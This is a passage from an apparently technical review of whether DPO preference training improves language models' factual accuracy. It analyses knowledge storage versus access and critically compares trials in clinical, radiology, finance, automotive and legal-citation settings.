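The first factor, storage, is the chance that the fact is in the model's weights. The second, access, is the chance that the model states a stored fact when asked. In an invented example, a model has stored 90 per cent of a set of drug facts and states 70 per cent of those correctly, so it is right 63 per cent of the time. Raising access to 90 per cent would bring accuracy to 81 per cent without teaching the model anything new. Apart from lucky guesses, which the formula leaves out, accuracy could not pass 90 per cent unless the model stored more of the facts.

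When a model summarizes a discharge note, the patient's metoprolol dose is in the note, not in the model's weights, so a wrong dose in the summary means the model failed to use information it had. Such failures are fairly common. In *ColaBench* (2026), a test of personal AI agents, a model recommended foot baths in an answer about nerve damage even though it had read the relevant guidance on heat risk.

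### Staying close to the reference model

Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that preference training mostly changes access, because the penalty for drifting keeps the model near its reference model. The ideal model maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far its output probabilities have moved. The reference model has a divergence of zero, and the ideal model must do at least as well on this combined goal. Therefore

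KL ≤ (rise in average score) / β.

They then assume that storage depends only on the model's output probabilities, and changes smoothly with them. Under that assumption, with L as a constant for how sensitive storage is,

change in storage ≤ L · √(KL / 2).

This guarantee is weak at ordinary settings. If β is 0.1 and the average score rises by 1, the divergence can be as large as 10, and with L at 1 the bound on the change in storage is 2.24. Storage is a share, so it can't change by more than 1, and the bound rules out nothing. The bound also applies to the ideal model, and a real model can drift further if it is trained too long. It isn't specific to storage either, because access also depends on the output probabilities.

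Preference training is likely to improve a model's access to facts it already knows more than it adds new ones, because adding a missing fact takes a much larger change to the weights. If a model gives the right dose a probability of 45 per cent and a wrong one 48 per cent, a small adjustment is enough to make the right dose the more frequent answer.

Scores on general tests are consistent with this. With Llama-3.1-8B, Yamamoto and Kawahara found that the average over six tests fell from 68.2 to 61.0 during continued pretraining, and then only to 59.7 during preference training. They had mixed in general preference data to limit forgetting, so the penalty may not be the only reason the second drop was smaller.

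### Facts that change over time

AToKE tests models on facts that were each true for a limited period. For example, the footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976, and a model has to give the right club for the period in question. Yamamoto and Kawahara continued pretraining on synthetic text about 8,819 such cases, which raised Llama's accuracy from 8.6 to 88.5 per cent. They then compared standard DPO, which lowered the model's accuracy, with their style-debiased loss.

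| Model | Rejected outputs that were wrong | After continued pretraining | After standard DPO | After style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73.4% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Standard DPO did the most damage where the largest share of rejected outputs was correct. In Llama, it mainly reduced accuracy on the new facts, while accuracy on the old ones fell only from 87.8 to 85.5 per cent.

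Yamamoto and Kawahara interpret the gains from their own loss as better access to knowledge the model already had. Both losses used the same correct answers as chosen outputs, so exposure to those answers can't fully explain the gains. But the preference pairs covered the same facts as the test, with about 44 pairs for each case. Where the model's own answer was wrong, training pushed it towards the right one, which could have taught it facts that continued pretraining had missed. Leaving some cases out of the preference pairs would have distinguished the two explanations.

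The results also come from a single random seed, and the same judge model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the pairs and scored the answers, with no human check. I still expect the large differences to hold up, because judging whether an answer names the right football club is easy. Longer answers don't explain the gains. Llama's answers grew from 6 words to 272 on average, mostly because some answers repeated the same sentence up to the length limit, but Gemma's stayed at 10.

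Even the better loss function made some answers worse. On questions about new facts with explicit dates, Qwen3 lost 1,001 correct answers and gained 725. In 72 per cent of the new errors, it gave the answer that belonged to a different case.

### Teaching new facts through fine-tuning

Earlier work on SFT suggested that fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times and counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then trained the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

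The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the training data contained half of each, test accuracy peaked at 43.0 per cent, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. By the time it had learned all the facts, accuracy was 38.8 per cent. Prolonged training on unknown facts alone cut its accuracy on the facts it had originally known best from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent.

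In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that training a model on the answer to one question also made that answer more likely as a response to other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned names similarly became more likely, even in unrelated contexts. The same process may have caused Qwen3 to mix up its cases.

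Gekhman and colleagues left DPO to future work, but the risk probably also applies to DPO when the chosen outputs contain facts the model doesn't have. Experts' texts and answers written with a search engine often contain such facts. On-policy pairs are safer in this respect because the model produced the chosen output itself.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

In an early study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) concluded that preference data was better at teaching style and conversational ability than new facts. They ran DPO on Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with each of 14 public datasets. The model's score on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, was 55.4 before training and between 54.7 and 55.7 afterwards. With the best dataset, its TruthfulQA score rose from 56.6 to 69.3 and its instruction-following score from 44.2 to 52.8.

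The flat MMLU scores are good evidence that DPO added little knowledge. They are weaker evidence about whether DPO changed how well the model retrieves knowledge it already had, because the right answer is listed in a multiple-choice question and the model only has to recognise it.

Recognition and recall can change separately. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. The model's score on open trivia questions fell from 65.0 to 44.0 per cent, while its MMLU scores rose slightly. In a sample of 300 questions that the model no longer answered correctly, format or wordiness caused 77 per cent of the failures. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90 per cent of the answers. Most of the apparent forgetting was therefore a change in how the model responded, and exact-match scoring made it look worse.

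Newer models seem to have more trouble recalling facts than storing them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original passage, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which reversed the question and answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact needed only one success to count as stored but four to count as known. Facts from Wikipedia are also more likely to be in the training data than a hospital's local guidelines.

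Reasoning before answering let the models recall 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. But it doesn't guarantee that long answers will be factual. In their work on rewards for factual reasoning, Chen and colleagues found that two reasoning models made false claims at rates 10 and 13 percentage points higher than comparable models that didn't reason.

### Does DPO improve access?

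To test this properly, the facts in the test must be absent from the training data. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, removed every test question that concerned the same fact as a training question. They then trained three models to answer without reasoning. These are their accuracies on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
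|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| SFT | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% |
| DPO | 30.5% | 23.1% | 22.9% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |

DPO barely helped, while online reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points. Since the models had no chance to learn the tested facts during training, the gain almost certainly came from better access to knowledge they already had. The researchers also drew up to 256 answers per question from the models before this training, and these usually included the answers that the models gave reliably afterward. This evidence is weaker, because a model with 256 attempts will sometimes guess a year or a country correctly.

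Online learning can reinforce a correct answer whenever it appears, even if it is rare. Training only on questions whose correct answer never came up in 128 attempts before training, about 18 per cent of the data, produced about 83 per cent of the full gain. Fixed pairs cannot reinforce a correct answer that first appears during training. On SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4 or 5 per cent, none of the methods helped, presumably because correct answers were too rare to reinforce.

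These results may differ from the large gains in claim precision that Tian and colleagues got from DPO because the tasks differ. A short question requires one particular fact, while someone writing a biography can choose which facts to include. DPO may be much better at teaching a model to avoid doubtful claims than at helping it find a particular fact. But Tian and colleagues' best model also stated more correct facts, so avoidance wasn't the whole effect.

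### When the chosen output becomes less likely

DPO can also make a correct answer harder to obtain, because the loss can fall even while the chosen output becomes less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained a small OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

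Ren and Sutherland trace the problem to the push against the rejected output. A model computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Pushing one token down lowers its score and raises the score of every other token in proportion to the probability it already has, so the most likely token gains the most. In an invented example, a model that has to give a dose favours 100 mg, and one large step pushes against 50 mg:

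| Dose | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mg (correct) | 10% | 5% |
| 50 mg (rejected) | 5% | 1% |
| 100 mg | 85% | 94% |

Both the wrong dose in the rejected output and the right dose have become rarer. In DPO, the push towards the chosen output counteracts this. If it applied at exactly the same point in the text as the push away from the rejected output, 25 mg would become more likely overall. In real outputs the preceding words often differ, so this gain isn't guaranteed.

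A fall in the chosen output's probability is harmless if the probability moves to other wordings of the same claims, such as "25 mg two times a day" for "25 mg twice daily". But the chosen output's probability tends not to recover with further training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.6 per cent of the chosen outputs that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probability of chosen outputs also fell on test prompts.

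The effect is worse when the rejected output was unlikely to begin with, which is another advantage of on-policy pairs. Ren and Sutherland therefore tried running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected outputs before DPO. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69 per cent of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude. Doing this with medical texts would mean teaching the model wrong doses and then relying on DPO to remove them, which seems risky.

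Razin and colleagues found that the chosen output loses the most probability when the model represents the two outputs similarly. This is a problem for pairs of summaries that differ only in the dose, which are the best pairs for separating fact from style. Removing the most similar pairs restored refusals in their experiment, but a hospital that did the same might throw away its most informative pairs. The hospital would do better to track both the margin and the probability of the correct dose during training.

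### Higher precision with fewer facts

Claim precision can rise even if storage and access to individual facts stay the same. In an invented example, a model answers a question about a drug before and after preference training:

| | Claims | Correct | Wrong | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| After | 8 | 7 | 1 | 87.5% |

The second answer is more precise but contains half as many true claims. The model may simply have learned to leave out the kinds of claims it often got wrong.

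Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful the errors are. If each correct claim adds 1 point and each wrong claim subtracts k points, the first answer scores 14 − 6k and the second scores 7 − k, so the second is better when k is above 1.4. A wrong dose or an invented court case surely deserves a larger penalty than that, while a wrong date in a patient's background history may not.

Declining to answer involves the same trade-off. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right, compared with 43.0 per cent when it answered everything. Out of 100 questions, it gave about 36 correct answers instead of 43, and 22 wrong ones instead of 57. Scored the same way as before, this is an improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least a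 fifth of the credit for a correct one.

### When saying less helps a professional

A refusal helps a clinician or lawyer when they can see it and it points to something they can check. If a model can't determine which dose is current, "check the metoprolol dose against the note" is much better than an unsupported answer of 50 mg. A lawyer who learns that the model found no supporting case can search for one, whereas an invented case wastes time or ends up in a court filing.

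Omissions are more dangerous, because readers often take them as information. If a discharge summary doesn't mention metoprolol, the family doctor may conclude that the patient has stopped taking it. If a legal memo leaves out the one contrary precedent, its advice may be wrong even though every case it cites is real. *ColaBench* includes an answer about scalp cooling that left out a contraindication, a reason why a particular patient shouldn't have the treatment. Claim precision doesn't measure such omissions, and rewards that also count correct claims don't solve the problem, since several minor facts can offset the missing warning in the score.

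Hedging helps only if the hedged claims are more likely to be wrong than the others. Suppose the model in the example keeps all 20 claims but marks six as uncertain. If five of those six are wrong, the 14 unhedged claims contain one error, and the reader knows which claims to check. If the model hedges at random, the unhedged claims are still about 70 per cent correct, and the hedges don't help the reader find the errors.

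A developer can check for harmful omissions by having a doctor list what each summary must contain, such as current drugs, doses, allergies and follow-up appointments. For each item, the test should record whether the summary states it correctly, states it wrongly, marks it as uncertain or omits it. A model that marks doses as uncertain where it used to state them wrongly has become safer, even if it has gained no medical knowledge. Claim precision may not distinguish it from a model that omits those doses instead.

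## What trials in medicine, law and other fields found

Researchers have reported that training on preference pairs with DPO improved models' performance on clinical exam questions, discharge summaries, X-ray reports, financial questions and car repair. Some of these gains are probably improvements in factual accuracy, but in several cases the scorer rewarded the same style as the training pairs did.

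### What a trial needs

A score can rise after DPO because the model makes fewer false claims, because it writes in a way the scorer likes, because it says less, or simply because it has had more training. To tell these apart, a trial should meet these requirements:

- The scorer is independent of the labels. If the same model or dataset supplies both, the trained model may only have learned what that source favours.
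- The researchers control for length. A model can raise its claim precision by saying less, and some scorers reward the opposite. The chest X-ray model in *CheXalign* more than doubled the length of its reports after DPO.
- Another copy of the model gets an equal amount of further SFT on the chosen outputs. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, this alone achieved most of DPO's gain.
- The model writes its own answers instead of recognising them in a list.
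- Experts judge the answers with the source in front of them, without knowing which model wrote what.

Not every trial needs to meet all five requirements. Length hardly matters when the answer is a single drug name, and a fixed answer key can replace much expert judgement. But none of the trials below meets every requirement that applies to it.

A general-purpose experiment illustrates the problem with a scorer that isn't independent. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) used 21,000 pairs from HaluEval, a public collection in which ChatGPT wrote the false answers, to run DPO on a very small model. The share of its answers that a detector marked as hallucinated fell from 85.5 to 37.7 per cent, but Chundru and Biswas acknowledge that the detector was also trained on HaluEval.

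The detector could also recognise many of the false answers without the source text. When the researchers removed that text, its F1 score on question answering fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the detector's alarms are right with how many errors it finds. The researchers suggest that the false answers were often implausible enough to spot without the source. DPO may therefore have taught the model to avoid answers that look like ChatGPT's false ones, whether or not its own claims were true. On biomedical claims, the detector was barely better than chance at ranking true claims above false ones.

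### Exam questions

Savage and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, on several clinical tasks. For each task, they compared the original model, their best SFT model, and that SFT model after DPO.

| Task and measure | Llama 3: original | SFT | DPO | Mistral: original | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, accuracy | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
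| Discharge summaries, score out of 5 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Who should answer a patient's message, F1 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Whether the message is urgent, F1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Recognising urinary infections, F1 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The 0.52 for Mistral comes from the article's abstract, while its results section gives 0.58.

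The exam questions are the best evidence of greater accuracy. The researchers took questions at the level of the US medical licensing exams and removed the answer options, so the models had to write their own answers. At least two physicians graded each answer to the 410 test questions against the answer key, and they agreed 97.2 per cent of the time. With DPO, Llama answered about 33 more questions correctly and Mistral about 29 more, and these gains are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003 and p = 0.004).

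In each pair, the chosen output was the correct option from the original exam question, and the rejected output was a wrong option picked at random. Because both were options for the same question, they probably differed little in style, so the main thing the model could learn from them was which answer was right.

Savage and colleagues didn't compare DPO with further SFT. But they chose how long to run SFT by finding where its error on held-out examples levelled off, so more SFT on the same answers would probably have added little. They don't report whether the physicians knew which model had written each answer. This matters less for short answers with a fixed key than it would for summaries.

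DPO had much less effect in a trial on car repair. *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, by Kumar, Amin and colleagues, describes a 3-billion-parameter model that Hitachi built to help mechanics find faults. The researchers continued pretraining on automotive text, ran SFT on automotive and general tasks, and finished with DPO. They tested the model on 876 multiple-choice questions based on practice material for a mechanics' certification exam.

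Accuracy was 44.41 per cent before DPO and 45.32 per cent after it, a gain of eight questions that could easily be chance. The automotive pretraining had a much larger effect, since the same SFT without it gave only 38.24 per cent. Multiple-choice scores also depend on how often a model picks each answer letter. The final model chose D 76 times, although D was correct 185 times, so a small change in how often it picks each letter could account for the eight questions.

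The preference pairs in this trial came from UltraFeedback, which isn't about cars. Kumar and colleagues plan to repeat DPO with automotive pairs. Their result fits the view that general preference pairs add little specialist knowledge. It doesn't contradict the medical result, because Savage and colleagues' pairs contained right and wrong answers to questions from the same kind of exam.

### Patient messages and discharge summaries

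Some of the gains Savage and colleagues report on patient messages are larger, but their cause is less clear. A single physician decided who should answer each message and whether it was urgent, so the scores measure agreement with that physician. Each decision also had only two possible answers, such as "physician" and "medical assistant". When SFT makes one answer more likely, it makes the other less likely, so the rejected outputs added no information.

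Llama's improvement from 0.58 to 0.74 therefore probably comes from the extra training or different training settings. Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while DPO enables deeper comprehension. Their experiments don't test that explanation, and Mistral's urgency score fell slightly after DPO.

The discharge summary task is closest to the metoprolol dose example, but it has the weakest design in the trial. The models summarised synthetic notes in two or three sentences. GPT-4 wrote all the chosen summaries, the older Llama 2 wrote all the rejected ones, and GPT-4 graded the results. Pairs like these train a model towards whatever is more typical of GPT-4 than of Llama 2, and GPT-4 may well give higher grades to writing like its own.

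DPO raised scores by 0.13 points out of 5 for Llama and 0.10 for Mistral. Both gains could be entirely stylistic, because GPT-4 gave each summary one overall score and did not count errors separately.

### Scores that mix accuracy with tone

Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy by Design*, conclude that preference training can improve factual accuracy without any factual labels. They trained three open models to answer questions from people who care for someone with Alzheimer's disease. A language model wrote both answers in each of 1,000 pairs, following a prompt with separate instructions for the two answers:

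| | Rejected output | Chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Complex but accurate | Simple but accurate |
| Medication and supplements | Prescribe them | Do not prescribe them |
| Tone | Rude and cold | Friendly and sympathetic |
| Length | 200 tokens | 100 tokens |

The instructions asked for accurate terminology in both answers, so the two weren't meant to differ in accuracy. Even so, Umucu and colleagues report that DPO improved factual consistency by about 7 to 10 per cent on average. They tested three models on three measures of factuality, and the nine individual gains ranged from 1 to 38 per cent.

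One of these measures came from a judge model that compared each answer with a reference answer and scored its correctness. A judge model also scored empathy. The two sets of scores are very similar:

| Model | Correctness before | After | Empathy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.730 | 0.782 | 0.696 | 0.725 |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 0.522 | 0.720 | 0.522 | 0.720 |
| Mistral | 0.706 | 0.755 | 0.707 | 0.756 |

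The scores are identical for DeepSeek and differ by only 0.001 for Mistral. This may be a copying error, or the judge may have rated the overall quality of each answer both times. Either way, the correctness scores are poor evidence of a separate gain in accuracy. The empathy scores are also inconsistent, since the article's text gives Llama's improvement as 0.71 to 0.83.

The other two measures also compared each answer with a reference written by a language model. One of them gave a score of 0.9 or more only if the reference supported every factual statement in the answer. A true statement that the reference didn't contain could therefore lower the score, which favours short answers. The chosen outputs were meant to be half as long as the rejected ones, so DPO probably shortened the models' answers. None of the measures corrects for this.

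Umucu and colleagues also state that SFT performed worse than DPO, but they don't give the figures. Some of the gain may still be real, because the rejected outputs prescribed medication, and a model that stops doing so will probably give less unsupported advice. The trial doesn't separate this effect from the changes in tone and length.

A trial in finance has a similar problem. In *Direct Preference Optimization Using Synthetic Data*, Pavlyshenko and Bulka trained Llama 3 with DPO on 33,000 pairs. The chosen outputs were the original answers from a public dataset. GPT-4o produced the rejected ones by leaving out important information, adding information that was often irrelevant, or changing the tone.

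GPT-4 rated the model's answers 4.77 out of 5 on average before training, 4.67 after SFT and 4.89 after DPO. The rewriting instructions for the preference pairs didn't call for false statements, so a financial model trained on these pairs may learn to give complete and relevant answers without becoming less likely to state a wrong interest rate.

### Removing one kind of false claim

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) chose a much narrower target, the comparisons with earlier scans that models often invent when writing reports from chest X-rays. A model given a single image may write that a shadow on the lung has grown, because radiologists often write such things when they have an earlier image to compare. These statements can also hide information, since a reader can't tell from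 "Cardiac size is unchanged" whether the heart is enlarged.

The researchers made pairs from 19,806 real reports. In each pair, the radiologist's original report was the rejected output and a version edited by GPT-4 was the chosen one. GPT-4 changed "consolidation has worsened" to "consolidation is present", for example, and deleted lines that meant nothing without the earlier scan. The original statements may well have been true, but the model could not have known that from one image, so the training addressed faithfulness to the input.

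The two reports in a pair were identical except for the edited lines. Banerjee and colleagues tried the standard DPO loss and two variants, one that gave the unedited lines half weight and one that gave them no weight. They also ran SFT on the edited reports for the same number of steps, a comparison missing from most of the other trials.

The table shows results on 1,383 test cases and an expert review of 33 of them. RadCliQ automatically measures how far a report differs from the radiologist's. It was designed to match radiologists' opinions, and lower scores are better. The RadCliQ figures here are for test reports that GPT-4 had edited in the same way.

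| Training | Lines per report that mention an earlier scan | RadCliQ | Reports with a major error, according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 1.38 | 64% |
| SFT on edited reports | 1.28 | 1.00 | 61% |
| DPO, standard loss | 0.42 | 1.28 | 64% |
| DPO, half weight on unedited lines | 0.28 | 1.36 | 85% |
| DPO, no weight on unedited lines | 0.39 | 1.32 | 70% |

DPO removed most of the invented comparisons, while SFT removed almost none. The researchers counted comparisons using a list of 43 terms, such as "unchanged" and "worse". This count agreed with the experts' count for 135 of 165 reports. The experts, who didn't know which model had written each report, also found fewer comparisons after DPO. Shorter reports would also lower this per-report count, but they are unlikely to explain a drop of two-thirds or more, because GPT-4 had deleted only about a tenth of the lines in the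 training reports.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better training text isn't enough and that the DPO loss itself is necessary. That conclusion is too strong, because GPT-4 missed many of the comparisons when it edited the training reports. The reports averaged about 2.95 comparisons each before editing and 1.17 after. A model that imitates the edited reports should write about as many, and the SFT model wrote 1.28. SFT might have worked much better with fully edited reports. DPO could reduce the comparisons further with the same imperfect text because it learns from the difference between the original and edited versions.

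The gain was also limited to this one kind of error. SFT improved the overall RadCliQ score far more than DPO did, and the experts found no fewer major errors after DPO. One variant's 85 per cent is only seven reports more than the untrained model's 64 per cent, so the difference could be partly chance. That variant also did significantly worse on an automatic measure of whether the findings matched the radiologist's.

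These errors were unusually easy to target because a few dozen terms, such as "unchanged", identify most of them. A model can learn to avoid those terms without learning to read an X-ray. Wrong drug doses can't be identified this way, because "50 mg" may be right in one discharge note and wrong in another.

### Treatment plans for infertility

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with other methods on 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. An 8-billion-parameter medical model had to explain its reasoning and state the type of infertility, a diagnosis, the treatment, the protocol for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose of the stimulating hormone.

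The researchers began with SFT. They then either added treatment guidelines to the prompt, ran DPO, or ran online reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers in every field except the diagnosis. These are the automatic scores on 821 cases the models hadn't seen:

| | SFT | SFT with guidelines | DPO | Online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type correct | 92.6% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
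| Treatment correct | 73.8% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Stimulation protocol correct | 63.7% | 59.4% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Average of these three | 76.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Diagnosis at least partly correct | 87.5% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| Diagnosis fully correct | 16.1% | 16.1% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
| Average dose error (units) | 43.9 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

DPO made little difference when the model chose from fixed categories. But it cut the share of at least partly correct answers by more than half when the model wrote the diagnosis in its own words, a loss that a multiple-choice test would have missed.

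Liu and colleagues describe the drop as instability but don't trace its cause. Each pair set the SFT model's own answer against a reference answer, and in some pairs the model's answer already had the right treatment and protocol. DPO may then have trained the model against correct content because of its wording, as happened in Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment with facts that change over time. Alternatively, a change in wording may have misled ChatGPT-4o, which judged the diagnoses.

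Longer DPO training did far more damage. Treatment accuracy was 75.0 per cent after one pass through the pairs and 12 per cent after two. In a third run, the researchers allowed up to ten passes but stopped early based on the loss on held-out pairs, and treatment accuracy was 9.4 per cent. The loss was therefore a poor guide to whether the model still gave correct answers, and a developer who relied on it could have kept the worse model.

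In the study's expert review, two specialists compared the SFT model's answers, the online-learning model's answers and the hospital's original plans in 100 cases, without knowing which was which. The review didn't include DPO. The specialists chose the SFT answer as the best 51.2 per cent of the time, the online-learning answer 26.2 per cent and the original plan 22.6 per cent. They marked hallucinations in 18.5 per cent of their judgements of the SFT answers and 15 per cent of those of the online-learning answers. They classed ten of these 67 hallucinations as potentially unsafe.

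These preferences are weak evidence even about SFT and online learning, because both specialists were co-authors of the study and they agreed only marginally. Their weighted kappa was 0.05, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It was low partly because they gave almost every answer a 4 or a 5 out of 5. But they also differed in their direct comparisons, where one preferred SFT to online learning 77.5 per cent of the time and the other 54 per cent.

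In the review, specialists rated how feasible each treatment plan was, but their ratings hardly depended on whether the dose matched the hospital's. For the SFT model, plans with the matching dose averaged 4.23 and the others 4.19. For online learning, the averages were 4.07 and 4.10. Some of the doses that didn't match may have been reasonable, since doctors adjust this hormone in steps of 25 units. Still, this weakness in expert ratings would also affect a trial of DPO, so reviewers in a trial, like annotators who label pairs, should check doses separately.

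### Legal citations and incomplete databases

The legal studies offer more evidence about how to measure DPO's effects than about what those effects are. According to Ovcharov, the legal language model SaulLM was trained with DPO on synthetic preferences that came from a stronger model and were not checked against real law. Such preferences can pass on the stronger model's style, and if that model accepts an invented case, the case can end up in a chosen output.

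*Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines DPO with better retrieval of legal documents. It reports better answers and concludes that both help reduce hallucinations. However, it leaves measures that focus on hallucination to future work, and some of its scores are based on text similarity, which can miss a single wrong article number.

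Pairs that differ in a single detail would address that weakness more directly. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) uses such pairs for regulations, where a correct analysis depends on details such as thresholds and the strength of an obligation.

Citations seem the easiest legal facts to check, because a program can look each one up in a database. Ovcharov tested this on four commercial models' answers to 100 questions about Ukrainian law. The score was the share of cited articles of legislation that appeared in a database of citations from Ukrainian court decisions. Ovcharov scored the same answers against two versions of the database, made about ten weeks apart. The first contained about 467,000 citations and the second 331 million.

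| Model | Citations found, smaller database | Citations found, larger database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.5% | 99.7% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 82.2% | 99.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 79.1% | 98.9% |

With the smaller database, 15 to 21 per cent of the citations seemed to be hallucinated, compared with 0.1 to 1.1 per cent with the larger one. The ranking of the models also changed, but the differences between them on 100 questions were too small to be reliable in either case.

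The smaller database mostly lacked articles that courts rarely cite. Suppose an article has k citations in the full set of records, and a database contains a random share p of those records. The chance that the article appears in the database at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The smaller database had roughly 0.15 per cent as many records as the larger one. At that share, an article with 2,000 citations has a 95 per cent chance of appearing, while one with 100 citations has a 14 per cent chance. The score therefore depended heavily on how common the cited articles were. Ovcharov confirmed this by removing records at random from the larger database and reproducing the models' scores on the smaller one with an average error of less than 2 percentage points.

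A check against a separate register of legislation supports the larger database. The smaller one had flagged 54 citations by another system, which searched court decisions before answering, but all 54 articles were real, including war crimes provisions that Ukrainian courts have applied often since 2022. The larger database flagged only four of 1,108 different citations. Two were clearly invented, with article numbers beyond the end of the code. One was a real article that no court decision in the database had cited, and Ovcharov couldn't classify the fourth, which may have been repealed.

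An incomplete database could easily mislead a trial of preference training, even if the trial used the same database before and after DPO, because training can change which articles a model cites. A model that learned to cite only the most common articles would appear to hallucinate less, even if it had never invented an article. If the developer also used the database to label the pairs, DPO would train the model to limit its citations in this way. Ovcharov recommends reporting the size and date of the database with every score.

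Even a complete database can only confirm that an article of law exists. A model can still cite a real article for a rule that the article doesn't contain, or cite an article that was no longer in force at the relevant time.

### The trials compared

The last column of the table shows which possible cause each study isolates. The table includes Ovcharov's study because it tests a scorer, although that test involved no training.

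| Study | Source of pairs | Scorer | Result | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage and colleagues, exam questions | Correct and incorrect exam options | Physicians with an answer key | Accuracy up from 28% to 36% and from 33% to 40% | DPO after SFT, but without equal further SFT |
| Savage and colleagues, discharge summaries | GPT-4's summaries against Llama 2's | GPT-4 | Score up from 4.21 to 4.34 and from 3.98 to 4.08 | DPO after SFT, with style and accuracy mixed |
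| Umucu and colleagues | One model's friendly and rude answers | Automatic comparison with model-written references | Reported factual gain of 7–10% | The combined effect of tone, length and prescribing |
| Pavlyshenko and Bulka | Original answers against GPT-4o's rewrites | GPT-4 | Score up from 4.67 to 4.89 | DPO after SFT, for completeness, relevance and tone |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Edited reports against the originals | List of terms, with a blinded expert check | 0.28–0.42 invented comparisons per report, against 1.28 with SFT | DPO against equal SFT, for one kind of false claim |
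| Liu and colleagues | Reference answers against the SFT model's own | Hospital records, with ChatGPT-4o for diagnoses | Average accuracy 76.0%, against 76.7% with SFT; partly correct diagnoses 41.3%, against 87.5% | DPO after SFT, but without equal further SFT |
| Kumar and colleagues | General pairs from UltraFeedback | Multiple-choice answer key | Accuracy up from 44.4% to 45.3% | General preference pairs after specialist training |
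| Ovcharov, citation score | None | Two versions of a citation database | 15–21% or 0.1–1.1% apparently hallucinated | The effect of database coverage |
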